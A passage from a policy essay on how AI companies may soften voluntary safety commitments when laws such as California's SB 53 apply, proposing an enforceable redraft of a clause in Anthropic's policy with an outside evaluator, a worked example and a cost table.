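A company can also limit its legal exposure by keeping its voluntary promises separate from the text it writes for regulators. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says it will address legal requirements that "exceed or differ from" what the policy covers "through separate documents". In a footnote, it adds that it does not use the statutory definition of catastrophic risk and deals with laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks".

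This arrangement lets the voluntary policy include ambitious goals that a cautious lawyer would otherwise delete, provided the compliance document satisfies the state. But the company could also put its firm promises in the voluntary policy and its hedged ones in the document that the state enforces.

OpenAI's documents offer slight evidence that legal enforcement invites more hedging. On outside scrutiny, its Preparedness Framework says "will", subject to several conditions, while the Frontier Governance Framework, written with the new laws in mind, says only "may". This is just one pair of sentences, and they concern slightly different kinds of outside help.

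Separate documents might not protect a company. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Attorney General could argue that Anthropic's voluntary policy meets this definition whatever its title. The act's ban on misleading statements also covers what a developer says in any document about managing catastrophic risk.

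The most direct remedy for softening is a legal minimum that companies cannot edit. SB 53 already imposes a few such duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days. On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed adding baseline safety standards and mandatory outside oversight (Rubio-Licht, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, 2026). The Attorney General and a state senator have also introduced a stricter bill (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). Companies would gain nothing by hedging a promise that only repeats the legal minimum, but they could still soften any promise that goes beyond it.

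### Redrafting one clause

Better drafting can make a promise enforceable without making it rigid. One candidate for redrafting is the promise in Appendix A of Anthropic's policy to "make a significant effort" to match a competitor's much better safeguard if it could do so at similar or lower cost. Anthropic decides whether it has strong evidence of a significant improvement and whether its effort was significant.

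For safeguards against misuse, the clause could instead read:

> If METR finds that a competitor's safeguard would at least halve the rate at which attackers get dangerous help from our models, and would add no more than 5 percent to the cost of running them, we will adopt it or an equally effective one within 90 days. METR will publish its finding. If we miss the deadline, we will announce this and release no new or updated model for 60 days. Any change that weakens this clause will take effect 90 days after we publish it.

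METR would have to agree to run the test. Suppose, for illustration, that it tries 10,000 attacks on Anthropic's current model and 80 succeed, but only 30 succeed when it adds a version of the rival's safeguard. The success rate has fallen by 62.5 percent, so the clause applies. If 50 had succeeded with the safeguard, the fall would have been 37.5 percent and Anthropic would have had no obligation under it. METR would need a large test, because a fall from eight successes to three in 1,000 attempts could easily be chance.

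Anthropic would keep a good deal of flexibility. It could choose a different safeguard that worked equally well, or decline to adopt one and accept the 60-day wait, which works as the price of an exit. Each change would still cost it something:

| Change | What it replaces | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | "Strong evidence" of a "significant improvement" | It might have to copy a safeguard that does well in tests but poorly in practice |
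| Named outside judge | Anthropic's own assessment | Staff time, access to sensitive systems, and the risk of an unwelcome finding |
| Deadline and 60-day wait | "A significant effort", with no duty to delay | Engineering work within 90 days, or lost sales and a possible loss of ground to rivals |
| Public notice | No duty to announce that the clause applies | Embarrassment, and a hint to attackers that its safeguards are weaker than a rival's |
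| 90-day delay for amendments | Changes that can take effect on the day of publication | Three months under a rule that may have turned out to be badly designed |

METR and Anthropic could reduce some of these drawbacks. METR could publish its conclusion without describing the successful attacks, and Anthropic could strengthen the clause immediately, because the delay applies only to changes that weaken it. The measurable trigger also makes the clause narrower, since a better way of protecting model weights would not lower the success rate of these attacks. Anthropic could keep the original wording for such safeguards.

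The redrafted clause would also increase Anthropic's legal exposure if it were part of a framework that SB 53 covers. To prove a violation of the current clause, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that Anthropic's effort was not "significant". METR's finding, the missed deadline and the date of the next release would be enough to prove a violation of the redrafted clause.
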